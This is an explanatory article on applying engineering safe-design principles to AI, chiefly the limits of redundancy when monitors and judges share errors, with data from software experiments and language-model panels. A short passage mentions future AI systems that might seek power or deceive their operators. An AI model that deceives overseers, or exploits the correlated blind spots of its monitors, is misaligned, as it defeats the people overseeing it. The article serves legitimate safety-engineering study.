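# Engineering safe-design principles applied to AI: redundancy, separation of duties, least privilege, fail-safes, feedback and transparency

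## The list of principles and where it came from

Safe-design principles are general rules that engineers follow when designing a system so that faults and misuse do less harm. Engineers developed them through work on bridges, aircraft, power plants and computer operating systems. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to apply them to artificial intelligence, especially to learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Researchers don't yet know whether these principles can make a learned model safe. The question is harder when the safeguard is itself a learned model, because the safeguard may fail on the same cases as the system it guards.

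### The eight principles

Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), a textbook for university students, gives eight principles and illustrates them with everyday examples.

| Principle | Definition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several components can each perform a critical function, so one failure is not enough to cause an accident | The handbrake slows a car whose foot brake works badly |
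| Transparency | Operators know enough about the system to use it safely | A pilot knows how to switch on the autopilot and how to override it |
| Separation of duties | No single person or program controls the whole process, so none can misuse it alone | Two people each hand out one of two chemicals that could explode when mixed |
| Least privilege | Each person or program has only the access that its task needs | A lock on each chemical cupboard keeps everyone else out |
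| Fail-safes | The system stays safe even when it stops working | Cable tension holds an elevator's brakes open; if the tension goes, the brakes clamp onto the rails |
| Antifragility | The system learns from past failures and becomes less likely to fail again | A person's immune system fights off an infection and resists the next one better |
| Negative feedback | Built-in processes push back against a change before it escalates | Sweat cools an overheated body |
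| Defense in depth | Several layers of defense work together, since each has weaknesses | A person avoids a virus by wearing a mask, keeping a distance and washing their hands |

The principles depend on one another. Dividing a task between people achieves little if each of them can access every part of it, so separation of duties needs least privilege, and defense in depth is a rule about combining the others. Hendrycks wants designers to build the principles in from the start. He applies them to the AI itself and also, for example, to the security system that controls access to it and the organisation that creates it. A principle could therefore fail inside a model and still be sound advice for the software and staff around it.

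### Safety engineering: parts that break

Six of the eight come from an earlier list. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika named seven principles that safety-critical industries share. The seventh, loose coupling, means keeping components from depending on one another so tightly that one failure quickly sets off the next. The textbook drops it and adds negative feedback and antifragility, an idea from the essayist Nassim Taleb. The quiz for *Safe Design Principles* on the book's website still gives "loose coupling" as the right answer for a driver who keeps well back from the car in front.

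Both lists draw on two older fields that deal with different threats. One of them, safety engineering, deals mainly with parts that break and people who make mistakes. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) knew of no fully general account of its principles, but he found four in use across many branches of engineering. Two are negative feedback and a chain of independent safety barriers, which is close to defense in depth. The other two, inherently safe design and safety factors, are missing from Hendrycks's list. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it, for example by using fireproof material rather than just keeping flammable material cool. A safety factor is a numerical reserve of strength. With a factor of 2, engineers design a bridge to carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice.

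Safety engineers usually try to eliminate hazards first, then make the remaining ones less likely, then control them when they occur, and then limit the damage (Leveson 2006, *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology). Most of the eight AI principles belong to the later steps. Sources also apply the labels inconsistently. Hansson counts the dead man's handle, which stops a train when the driver falls asleep, as negative feedback, while Leveson calls it a fail-safe.

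Earlier work on machine learning did keep the two missing principles. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) started from inherently safe design, safety reserves, "safe fail" and procedural safeguards. He took inherently safe design to mean models that people can interpret and that rely on causes rather than correlations. That was a reasonable aim for a small model that predicts one outcome, but it is much harder to reach with a large language model, whose useful abilities are often hazards too. A safety factor is also hard to apply to a language model, because it requires a measurable load and there is no agreed unit for one.

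### Computer security: people who misuse a system

Computer security assumes that somebody will try to get around the rules. Its classic list of principles dates from 1975, when many people had begun to share one large computer. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. A secure system must prevent *all* unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, a designer would have to show that he had anticipated every possible threat. Nobody could do this for a large system, and penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all ended with users obtaining information they had no right to. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offered eight principles drawn from experience, as a second-best to a method that could guarantee security.

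| Saltzer and Schroeder's principle | Meaning | In Hendrycks's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple enough to inspect line by line | No |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | Partly, under fail-safes |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | No |
| Open design | Depend on secret keys, never on a secret design | Loosely, under transparency |
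| Separation of privilege | Require two keys, which different people or programs can hold | Yes, as separation of duties |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user the fewest privileges that the job needs | Yes, under the same name |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on | No |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use and close to the user's own picture of it | Loosely, under transparency |

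They added two principles from physical security that apply only imperfectly to computers, and neither is in Hendrycks's list. One is to compare the resources an attack requires with those the attacker has. The other is to record every break-in reliably, which can replace more elaborate mechanisms that prevent loss completely.

The partial matches differ in some ways. Fail-safe defaults concern permissions, not machinery. A programmer's mistake in a list of what to allow tends to make the system refuse something it should permit, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of what to forbid tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. Separation of privilege is narrower than separation of duties. Opening a bank's safe-deposit box is a single act that needs two keys, whereas the two people in the chemical store do different jobs, and neither approves the other's work.

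The most interesting omission is the principle of least common mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake in a mechanism everyone depends on can harm everyone, so designers should prefer parts that each user can replace. The closest principle in the 2022 list is loose coupling, which is the principle the textbook left out. Yet when the same trained model does the work and checks it, that model is a shared mechanism of this kind.

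Software engineers had already brought the two fields together by the time AI researchers looked for principles. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Google's handbook *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) for fail-safes, and the handbook also covers least privilege, understandability, defense in depth, role separation and redundancy.

### A different selection

The choice of principles is partly a matter of taste. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning in production, recommends six strategies: keeping humans in the loop, making automated actions reversible, putting guardrails outside the model, installing an independent system that detects mistakes and intervenes, using redundancy, and keeping a component's mistakes from spreading. Only redundancy appears by name in both books, and the Carnegie Mellon chapter recommends it against random mistakes,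 mainly those of hardware. Hendrycks's list has no separate entries for reversible actions or human oversight.

The Carnegie Mellon book treats every learned model as an unreliable component and advises on how to build a safe system around it. Hendrycks, by contrast, has in mind future systems that might seek power or deceive their operators, so he is as concerned with misuse by a component as with its breakdown. That is why the security principles, separation of duties and least privilege, have a larger place in his list.

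### Reliability, safety and security

The lists mix three goals that can conflict. Reliability means that a component consistently does what its specification requires. Engineers often express it in "nines". A component that works with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines of reliability, so 99.9% is three nines. Safety means preventing accidents, which are unplanned events that cause harm. Security means that the system withstands people who want it to fail, although practitioners often define their field more broadly. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the first chapter of Ross Anderson's standard textbook, describes the aim as a system that stays "dependable in the face of malice, error, or mischance".

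A tank of flammable gas, an example the Carnegie Mellon chapter takes from Leveson, shows how reliability differs from safety. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure makes the tank safer, even if its walls are thin. The tank also needs security, because the valve gives no protection if someone who wants an explosion can screw it shut.

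Safety and security can require opposite designs. *Reliability, security, and AI risk*, a set of notes from an information-security textbook, gives the example of an electronic door lock in a power cut. A designer worried about fire would have the door unlock so that people can get out, while one worried about burglars, who might cut the power themselves, would keep it locked.

High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists this first among the lessons that AI developers should take from Leveson. Hendrycks gives an example in which every part worked. In 1999, the legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded during the descent, and the sensors in them registered a landing. The software was designed to switch off the engines after touchdown, so it switched them off while the craft was still in the air.

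The distinction affects how to read an AI test result. If a model answers 999 of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly, it has three nines of reliability on requests of that kind. That figure does not measure the damage done by the one wrong answer, which is none in a game but may be a death in a car. It also does not limit what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker searches for requests that fail rather than drawing them at random.

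### What a learned, general-purpose model is

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, then train the network further on example answers, ratings and tasks with checkable results. The result is a file of numbers. It contains no written rule such as "do not delete files without permission", even if the model nearly always behaves as though there were one.

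The model is general-purpose because people use this one file for many tasks that its makers did not list in advance, such as translation, programming and answering medical questions. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools like a file system, an email account or a means of payment and lets it act in steps. Three of its properties make the classical principles harder to apply.

Learned models have no complete specification. An engineer can specify a car's maximum stopping distance and test the brakes against it, but according to the Carnegie Mellon chapter, developers of a learned model may be unable even to define a correct output. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a survey, concludes that conventional engineering safety standards do not apply directly to the design of learning algorithms, and recommends limiting what such components are allowed to do. Such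 limits would make a general-purpose model much less valuable to its users, who pay for its breadth.

The model also has no parts with known failure rates. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail because thousands like it have worn out in service. A network's weights do not divide into components with separate functions and failure records, and an error rate on a test describes only performance on that test. *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* (2019) argues more generally that machine learning lacks a framework for reasoning about failures and their consequences, like those that builders of bridges and nuclear plants have had to develop. The difference is one of degree, since Hansson notes that even in ordinary engineering only some failure rates are reasonably well known, and that new materials and complex new software have always escaped such estimates. He sees this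 as a reason to use multiple barriers, because they also protect against errors in the designer's own calculations.

Finally, copies of a model are identical, whereas two brake pads from one factory differ slightly and wear at different speeds. Two copies of a weights file contain the same numbers, so they give the same probabilities to the same possible answers. Randomness in how the software picks an answer can make two runs differ, but both copies still lack whatever the training failed to teach. Leveson's notes make the related point that errors in conventional software are design errors. A design error is present in every copy from the start, so it can lead to a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together for one shared reason.

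### Hendrycks's own reservations

Hendrycks warns that, depending on the system, some of the eight principles "might be less useful or even counterproductive". He also advises against applying a safety method from rockets or power plants directly to AI, because hazardous technologies differ too much. Saltzer and Schroeder meant their own list as a set of warnings, so a design that violates a principle deserves a careful second look but may turn out to be fine.

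Hendrycks works through the case of redundancy. Extra components make a system more complex, which produces unplanned interactions. For instance, two monitoring systems may give contradictory instructions, leaving operators unsure which to believe. Layers of defense can also interfere with each other. A person who avoids infection by avoiding other people may end up with a weaker immune system. These objections all concern interactions between safeguards, but a backup that runs on a second copy of the same model can be useless without any interaction, if the input that defeats one copy also defeats the other.

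## Independent failures: the assumption behind redundancy

How much redundancy helps depends on how often the redundant parts fail at the same time.

### The product rule

Suppose a cooling pump fails to start on one demand in a hundred, so its failure probability *p* is 0.01. The plant installs a second pump that could do the whole job alone. If the failures are independent, learning that one pump has failed does not change the chance that the other has, and the probabilities multiply. Both then fail with probability *p*², or once in 10,000 demands. In general, *n* such parts all fail with probability *p*ⁿ, so three pumps would all fail once in a million demands.

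This works for pumps because one working pump is enough. When computers give different answers, the system also has to select one, usually by majority vote. A system of three voting parts fails when at least two parts fail, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ if the parts fail independently. At *p* = 0.01 that is about 0.0003, roughly thirty times lower than the probability that a single part fails.

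By this arithmetic, engineers could build arbitrarily reliable systems from arbitrarily unreliable components. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, calls such results little more than "mathematical curiosities", because assuming complete independence is rarely, and probably never, justified.

### The beta factor

Two pumps may depend on the same power cable, or the same technician may have serviced both of them wrongly. The nuclear industry led the work on such common-cause failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date its first modelling guideline to 1975. A simple way to include them is the beta factor, β, which is the probability that when one part fails, the others have failed too from the same cause. Each part then has a shared failure probability of β*p* and a separate one of (1 − β)*p*. The chance that all *n* parts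 fail is approximately

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01 and a tenth of failures shared, the benefit of adding parts almost disappears after the second:

| Number of parts | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding pumps cannot reduce the failure rate below β*p*, which here is one in a thousand. A β of 0.1 isn't pessimistic, since Littlewood cites an earlier engineering review that had some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. The review considered a system of three voting parts that should fail no more than once in a thousand demands. If the parts failed independently, each could fail on up to 1.8% of demands, but realistic common causes lower that limit to 0.5%.

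The model also treats β as a constant, which Littlewood questions. Testing and maintenance might remove mostly faults that affect a single part and leave shared faults in place. β would then rise as the parts improve, so a value measured on mediocre parts would be too low for good ones. He found little hard evidence for or against this.

### Wear-out faults and design faults

A wear-out fault develops as a part ages, for example when a bearing corrodes or a seal cracks. Like the brake pads in the previous section, two pumps from one factory tend to wear out at different times. A design fault is a mistake in the plan, so every copy has it.

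Eckhardt and colleagues, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, describe the independence of failures as generally accepted for physical wear-out, but they don't think it automatically extends to software. Leveson noted that all software faults are design faults, a term that includes coding and specification errors. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*, if identical copies of a program receive the same input, a fault triggered in one is triggered in all of them. If each copy fails with probability *p*, the probability that they all fail together is therefore also *p*, however many copies there are.

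Copies can still help when they run under slightly different conditions. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of its software on loosely synchronised machines, and Littlewood and colleagues cite a study in which this arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures. Many of those failures required a particular operating system state, which didn't occur on both machines at once. In another experiment, researchers made small changes to inputs on which a program had failed and ran it again. Depending on the fault, it failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. Duplication therefore gives some protection against faults that depend on timing or an exact value, but hardly any against faults triggered by a broad class of inputs.

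Hardware has design faults too. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three of its redundant parts. They argue that separate designs can also share faults. Some parts of a difficult intellectual problem are harder than others, so even people who work separately tend to make the same mistakes, such as mishandling the boundary cases. They add that hardware designers look for ways in which several parts could fail together and then change the design, rather than counting on chance differences between designs to remove such faults.

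### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Many software engineers at the time expected programs written by separate teams to fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. Related designs with two programs were already in service, including on the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. Some advocates argued that with voting, each program could be less reliable and therefore cheaper, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

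All of this depended on the programs failing independently, so Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test that. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The task, a simple anti-missile system, came originally from an aerospace company. Each program read simulated radar reflections, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

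Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain the overlap.

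The faults show how this happened. One condition required checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. A shared mistake does not always make programs fail together. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as precise as comparing the angles themselves. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but the mistake made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

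### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They objected that the programmers were students on a course, that the task was small and that the testing was inadequate. They thought a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, which used six programs in six languages, they found 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical.

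Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their best point is that a voting system fails when several programs are wrong on the same input, which can happen through faults that look unrelated and sit in different parts of the code. The critics had counted identical faults instead and, according to the reply, had published no test of whether failures coincided. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had repeated the analysis on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because every program in these experiments was small and written by students, but it applies equally to the critics' own evidence.

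Redundancy still improved reliability on average in the 1986 data. A single program failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, while a majority vote of three programs failed on only 0.004%. That is more than a tenfold improvement, but if the failures had been independent, the vote would have been wrong on only about 0.0001% of cases. Littlewood and colleagues also note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a buyer who picked three programs at random could have done worse than one who picked a single good program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents and again found both joint failures and an average benefit from voting.

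### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why programs written independently do not fail independently. The difficulty of an input *x* is measured by θ(*x*), the share of all the programs competent programmers might write for a task that would fail on *x*. Two programs drawn independently at random from this population both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², so the product rule holds exactly for that one input.

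In service, though, nobody knows which input comes next, so the probability has to be averaged over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate, so the first term is the joint failure rate given by the product rule. Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, which is also its covariance with itself. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the two programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even though their authors worked independently.

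An example with two kinds of input makes this concrete. Let 90% of inputs be easy, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 10% be hard, with a failure rate of 9.1%. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01, the same as for the pumps. The chance that two programs both fail is

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 0.00083,

about eight times the 0.0001 that the product rule gives. The reason is that a failure carries information about the input. Once the first program has failed, the input is a hard one with a probability of 91%, and the chance that the second program fails too rises from 1% to about 8%.

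Adding more programs can partly make up for this. For one plausible-looking distribution of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a voting system would need 17 programs to reach a failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. But if more than half of the population of programs would fail on certain inputs, adding programs makes a correct majority on those inputs less likely. Such inputs can keep the system's failure rate from falling below a certain level, and can even make a large voting system less reliable than a single program.

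The model is hard to apply in practice because estimating θ(*x*) for an input requires running many independently written programs on it. The model can show that the product rule is too optimistic, but it cannot predict how reliable a particular pair of programs will be.

### Deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all authors find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They considered two programs written by different methods A and B, for instance in different programming languages or with different testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

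P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose that in the example above method B also has trouble with a tenth of the inputs, but a completely different tenth from method A. Both methods still fail 1% of the time on average. But a program from A and a program from B fail together only about 0.0019% of the time, about a fifth as often as independent programs would, because each method is reliable on the inputs that give the other trouble.

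Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation for a real system. They report that the correlation was positive in the 1986 data and negative only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. It is safer to conclude only that, when both methods produce equally reliable programs, mixing them is on average at least as good as taking two programs from one method, provided that one correct program is enough. Even this can fail with majority voting, and in some constructed examples using three different methods does worse than using one.

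A second program built with a different but less reliable method may fail so often overall that it catches fewer of the first program's failures than another program built with the first method would.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same covariance to AI systems that write and check software. One function gives the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in a given situation, and the other gives the chance that the verifier misses it. Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence by dividing the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio above 1 means that the two tend to fail together. The ratio is specific to each pair, so a verifier could be nearly independent of one builder and useless for another.

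### The joint error of two checkers

For two checkers that have already been built, a simpler formula uses only three numbers. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their error rates, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who study pairs of language models that judge the same claims, write the share of false claims that both accept as

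P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The error rates alone also set limits. Both checkers can't be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so the joint error is at most the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂. It is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%, the range looks like this:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Both wrong | Share of the better checker's errors that the other one catches |
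|---|---|---|
| −0.08 (lowest possible) | 0% | 100% |
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

With these two error rates, the second checker could catch nine in ten of the better checker's mistakes or none of them. The correlation can be at most 0.69 here because checkers that err at different rates can't make exactly the same mistakes. Two copies that always answer alike have a correlation of 1, and their joint error is *p*.

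However, a more accurate second checker can be better than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's. If the first checker errs on 10% of cases and the second errs on 5%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, both are wrong on 2.5% of cases. With a fully independent second checker that errs on 30% of cases, both are wrong on 3%.

Independence was appealing largely because it seemed to avoid a huge amount of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 tests without a failure are needed for 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a thousand demands. If two such programs failed independently, an engineer could multiply their failure rates and claim one failure in a million demands. Without that assumption, the engineer must test the pair together, which by the same calculation takes about 4.6 million tests without a joint failure. Butler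 and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the far stricter targets of life-critical software, no experiment could justify the independence assumption and the other arguments for it were too weak to take it as given.

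## Redundancy with language models: what has been measured

Engineers can test language models together far more cheaply than pumps or flight software. They give dozens of models the same questions and count how often several fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models from 21 providers this way for about $270 in usage fees.

Redundancy can take four forms with language models, and each varies something different.

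| Arrangement | What varies | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked several times | The random choice of words | Slips that occur on only a few runs | Anything the model gets wrong on most runs |
| One model, given different prompts | The instructions too | Misreadings that depend on the wording | Gaps in the model's knowledge or judgement |
| Several models from one developer | Size, version and part of the training | Faults of a single model | Faults from the developer's own data and methods |
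| Models from several developers | The developer's data and methods too | Faults of a single developer | Faults from text and methods that all developers use |

The measurements broadly support this order, but they also show that models from different developers share many of their mistakes.

### Asking one model several times

Because software picks a model's words partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. Many developers sample several answers and use the most common one, a method called self-consistency. For a given question, each sample is an independent draw with the same chance of being wrong, and that chance varies from question to question, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

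Voting therefore helps on questions that the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. On a question with two possible answers, if the model is right 60% of the time, a vote of nine samples is right 73% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote's accuracy drops to 27%, and adding samples lowers it further. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another, according to Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026).

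Agreement among the samples is also weak evidence that they are right. Althoubi cites an experiment in which, when more than four-fifths of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on one of these science questions, the model was still wrong 48% of the time. The figure is rough, because students on a course collected the data and did not record which version of the model they used.

Althoubi's own experiment used Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference comes from the reasoning. For each problem, Althoubi sampled eight answers and calculated how often two wrong answers were identical. Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller Qwen3 model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without.

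Reasoning also made the model wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Across the eight models that Althoubi tested, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on the mathematics problems, with or without reasoning. This is a useful gain, but voting would have removed nearly all the errors if the samples had failed independently of the question. Voting over repeated runs makes a judge much safer if it approves a harmful action by chance on one run in ten. It helps much less if the judge misunderstands the action, because the judge will then probably approve it on nearly every run.

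### Nine judges and two votes

Developers also use several different models to grade an answer and then follow the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

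The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To turn this into a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ̄, their average is as noisy as that of

n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ̄)

independent judges. For this panel that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind can't raise the number above 1/ρ̄, which is about 2.6.

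The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the panel would have been right on about 94% if the same judges had erred independently. On two similar datasets, the majority did worse than the best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

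People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are minority opinions, but this explains only part of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli also estimated that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same tasks, but that comparison is rough because it draws labels from pooled totals and does not follow individuals.

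The effective number of votes describes an average, but a safeguard could use another rule, such as blocking an action whenever any judge objects. All nine judges were wrong together on only 5.1% of the sentence pairs, while the best judge alone was wrong on 28%. But the judges disagreed on 68% of the pairs, and a person or another program would have to settle those.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

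### Changing the prompt

A designer can give each copy of a model different instructions, such as asking one to look for legal problems and another for security problems. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and increased the randomness of the answers, and each time the panel was still worth 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason in writing first lowered the number to 1.94. The experiment therefore shows that the shared wording did not cause the shared errors. But every change applied to all nine judges at once, so the experiment did not test how well a panel would do if each member had its own prompt.

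*SynthAVE* (2026) comes closer to testing that, using a panel of 21 judges with different prompts and model families to check labels for online shopping data. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Judges from the same family were largely redundant, so a new prompt added little compared with a new family. The panel still outperformed every member, which most of Kohli's panels did not.

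### Models from different developers

A model family is a group of related models, usually from one developer. Four studies compared error correlations within families and across them.

| Study | Task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | A mix of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
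| *SynthAVE* | Labels for shopping data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Using models from different developers lowered the correlation in every row, but sometimes only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs of judges came from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the most alike at 0.60. Replacing repeated samples from one model with different models makes a larger difference. In another test by Chen, the correlation was 0.80 among repeated samples from one model and 0.42 among six models of similar accuracy.

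Gorbett and colleagues examined whether the lower correlation reduces harm. They used 15 open models from five families and measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. The correlations in the table come from probes, simple classifiers they trained to predict whether a claim is true from the numbers a model computes while reading it. With one type of probe, two models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time if they came from the same family and 8.9% if they came from different families. With another type, the rate was lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

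The formula for two checkers in the previous section explains why so little changed. The joint error is the product of the two error rates plus a correlation term. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the three families that had several models each, because the other two happened to contain less accurate models. With the first type of probe, the correlation term fell from 4.9% of false claims within families to 3.8% across them, while the product of the error rates rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Using a different family therefore reduced the joint error by about one percentage point. The joint error of individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer learns much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who developed the models.

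Improving accuracy had a larger effect. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers and adjusted for their tendency to say yes, two models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. Reading the same models with the first type of probe reduced this to 9.1%. Almost all the improvement came from fewer errors, since the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before. The second probe still exposed only about two-fifths of the better one's mistakes.

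Measuring how often two models make the same error normally requires cases with known answers, which a company may not have for its own work. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this need by showing both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the shared error rate. In written answers, adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, this count included between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

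Diversity can also reduce accuracy if it brings in weaker models. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On the harder exam questions, the vote was ten percentage points less accurate on average, because weaker models outvoted the best one. But when Chen used models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that a second model can correct a weaker one on competition mathematics, but could not establish an advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

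### Questions that every model gets wrong

A system that picks one of its models' answers fails whenever all the answers are wrong. Chen found that 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, defeated all 67 models. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The 5.2% may also be too high because the automatic grading, which Chen notes is sensitive to how a model writes its answer, may have marked some correct answers wrong. The best of Chen's models scored only 84%, whereas much smaller models in Althoubi's experiment scored about 95% on the same benchmark.

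The form of the question strongly affected how often all the models failed together. On the multiple-choice version of the science questions, Chen found that at least one of the 52 models tested answered each of the 130 questions correctly. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 questions and had the models write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. There were ten questions that no model answered correctly. Multiple choice hides such failures because, with enough models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group of models look better than it would be at writing code or advice.

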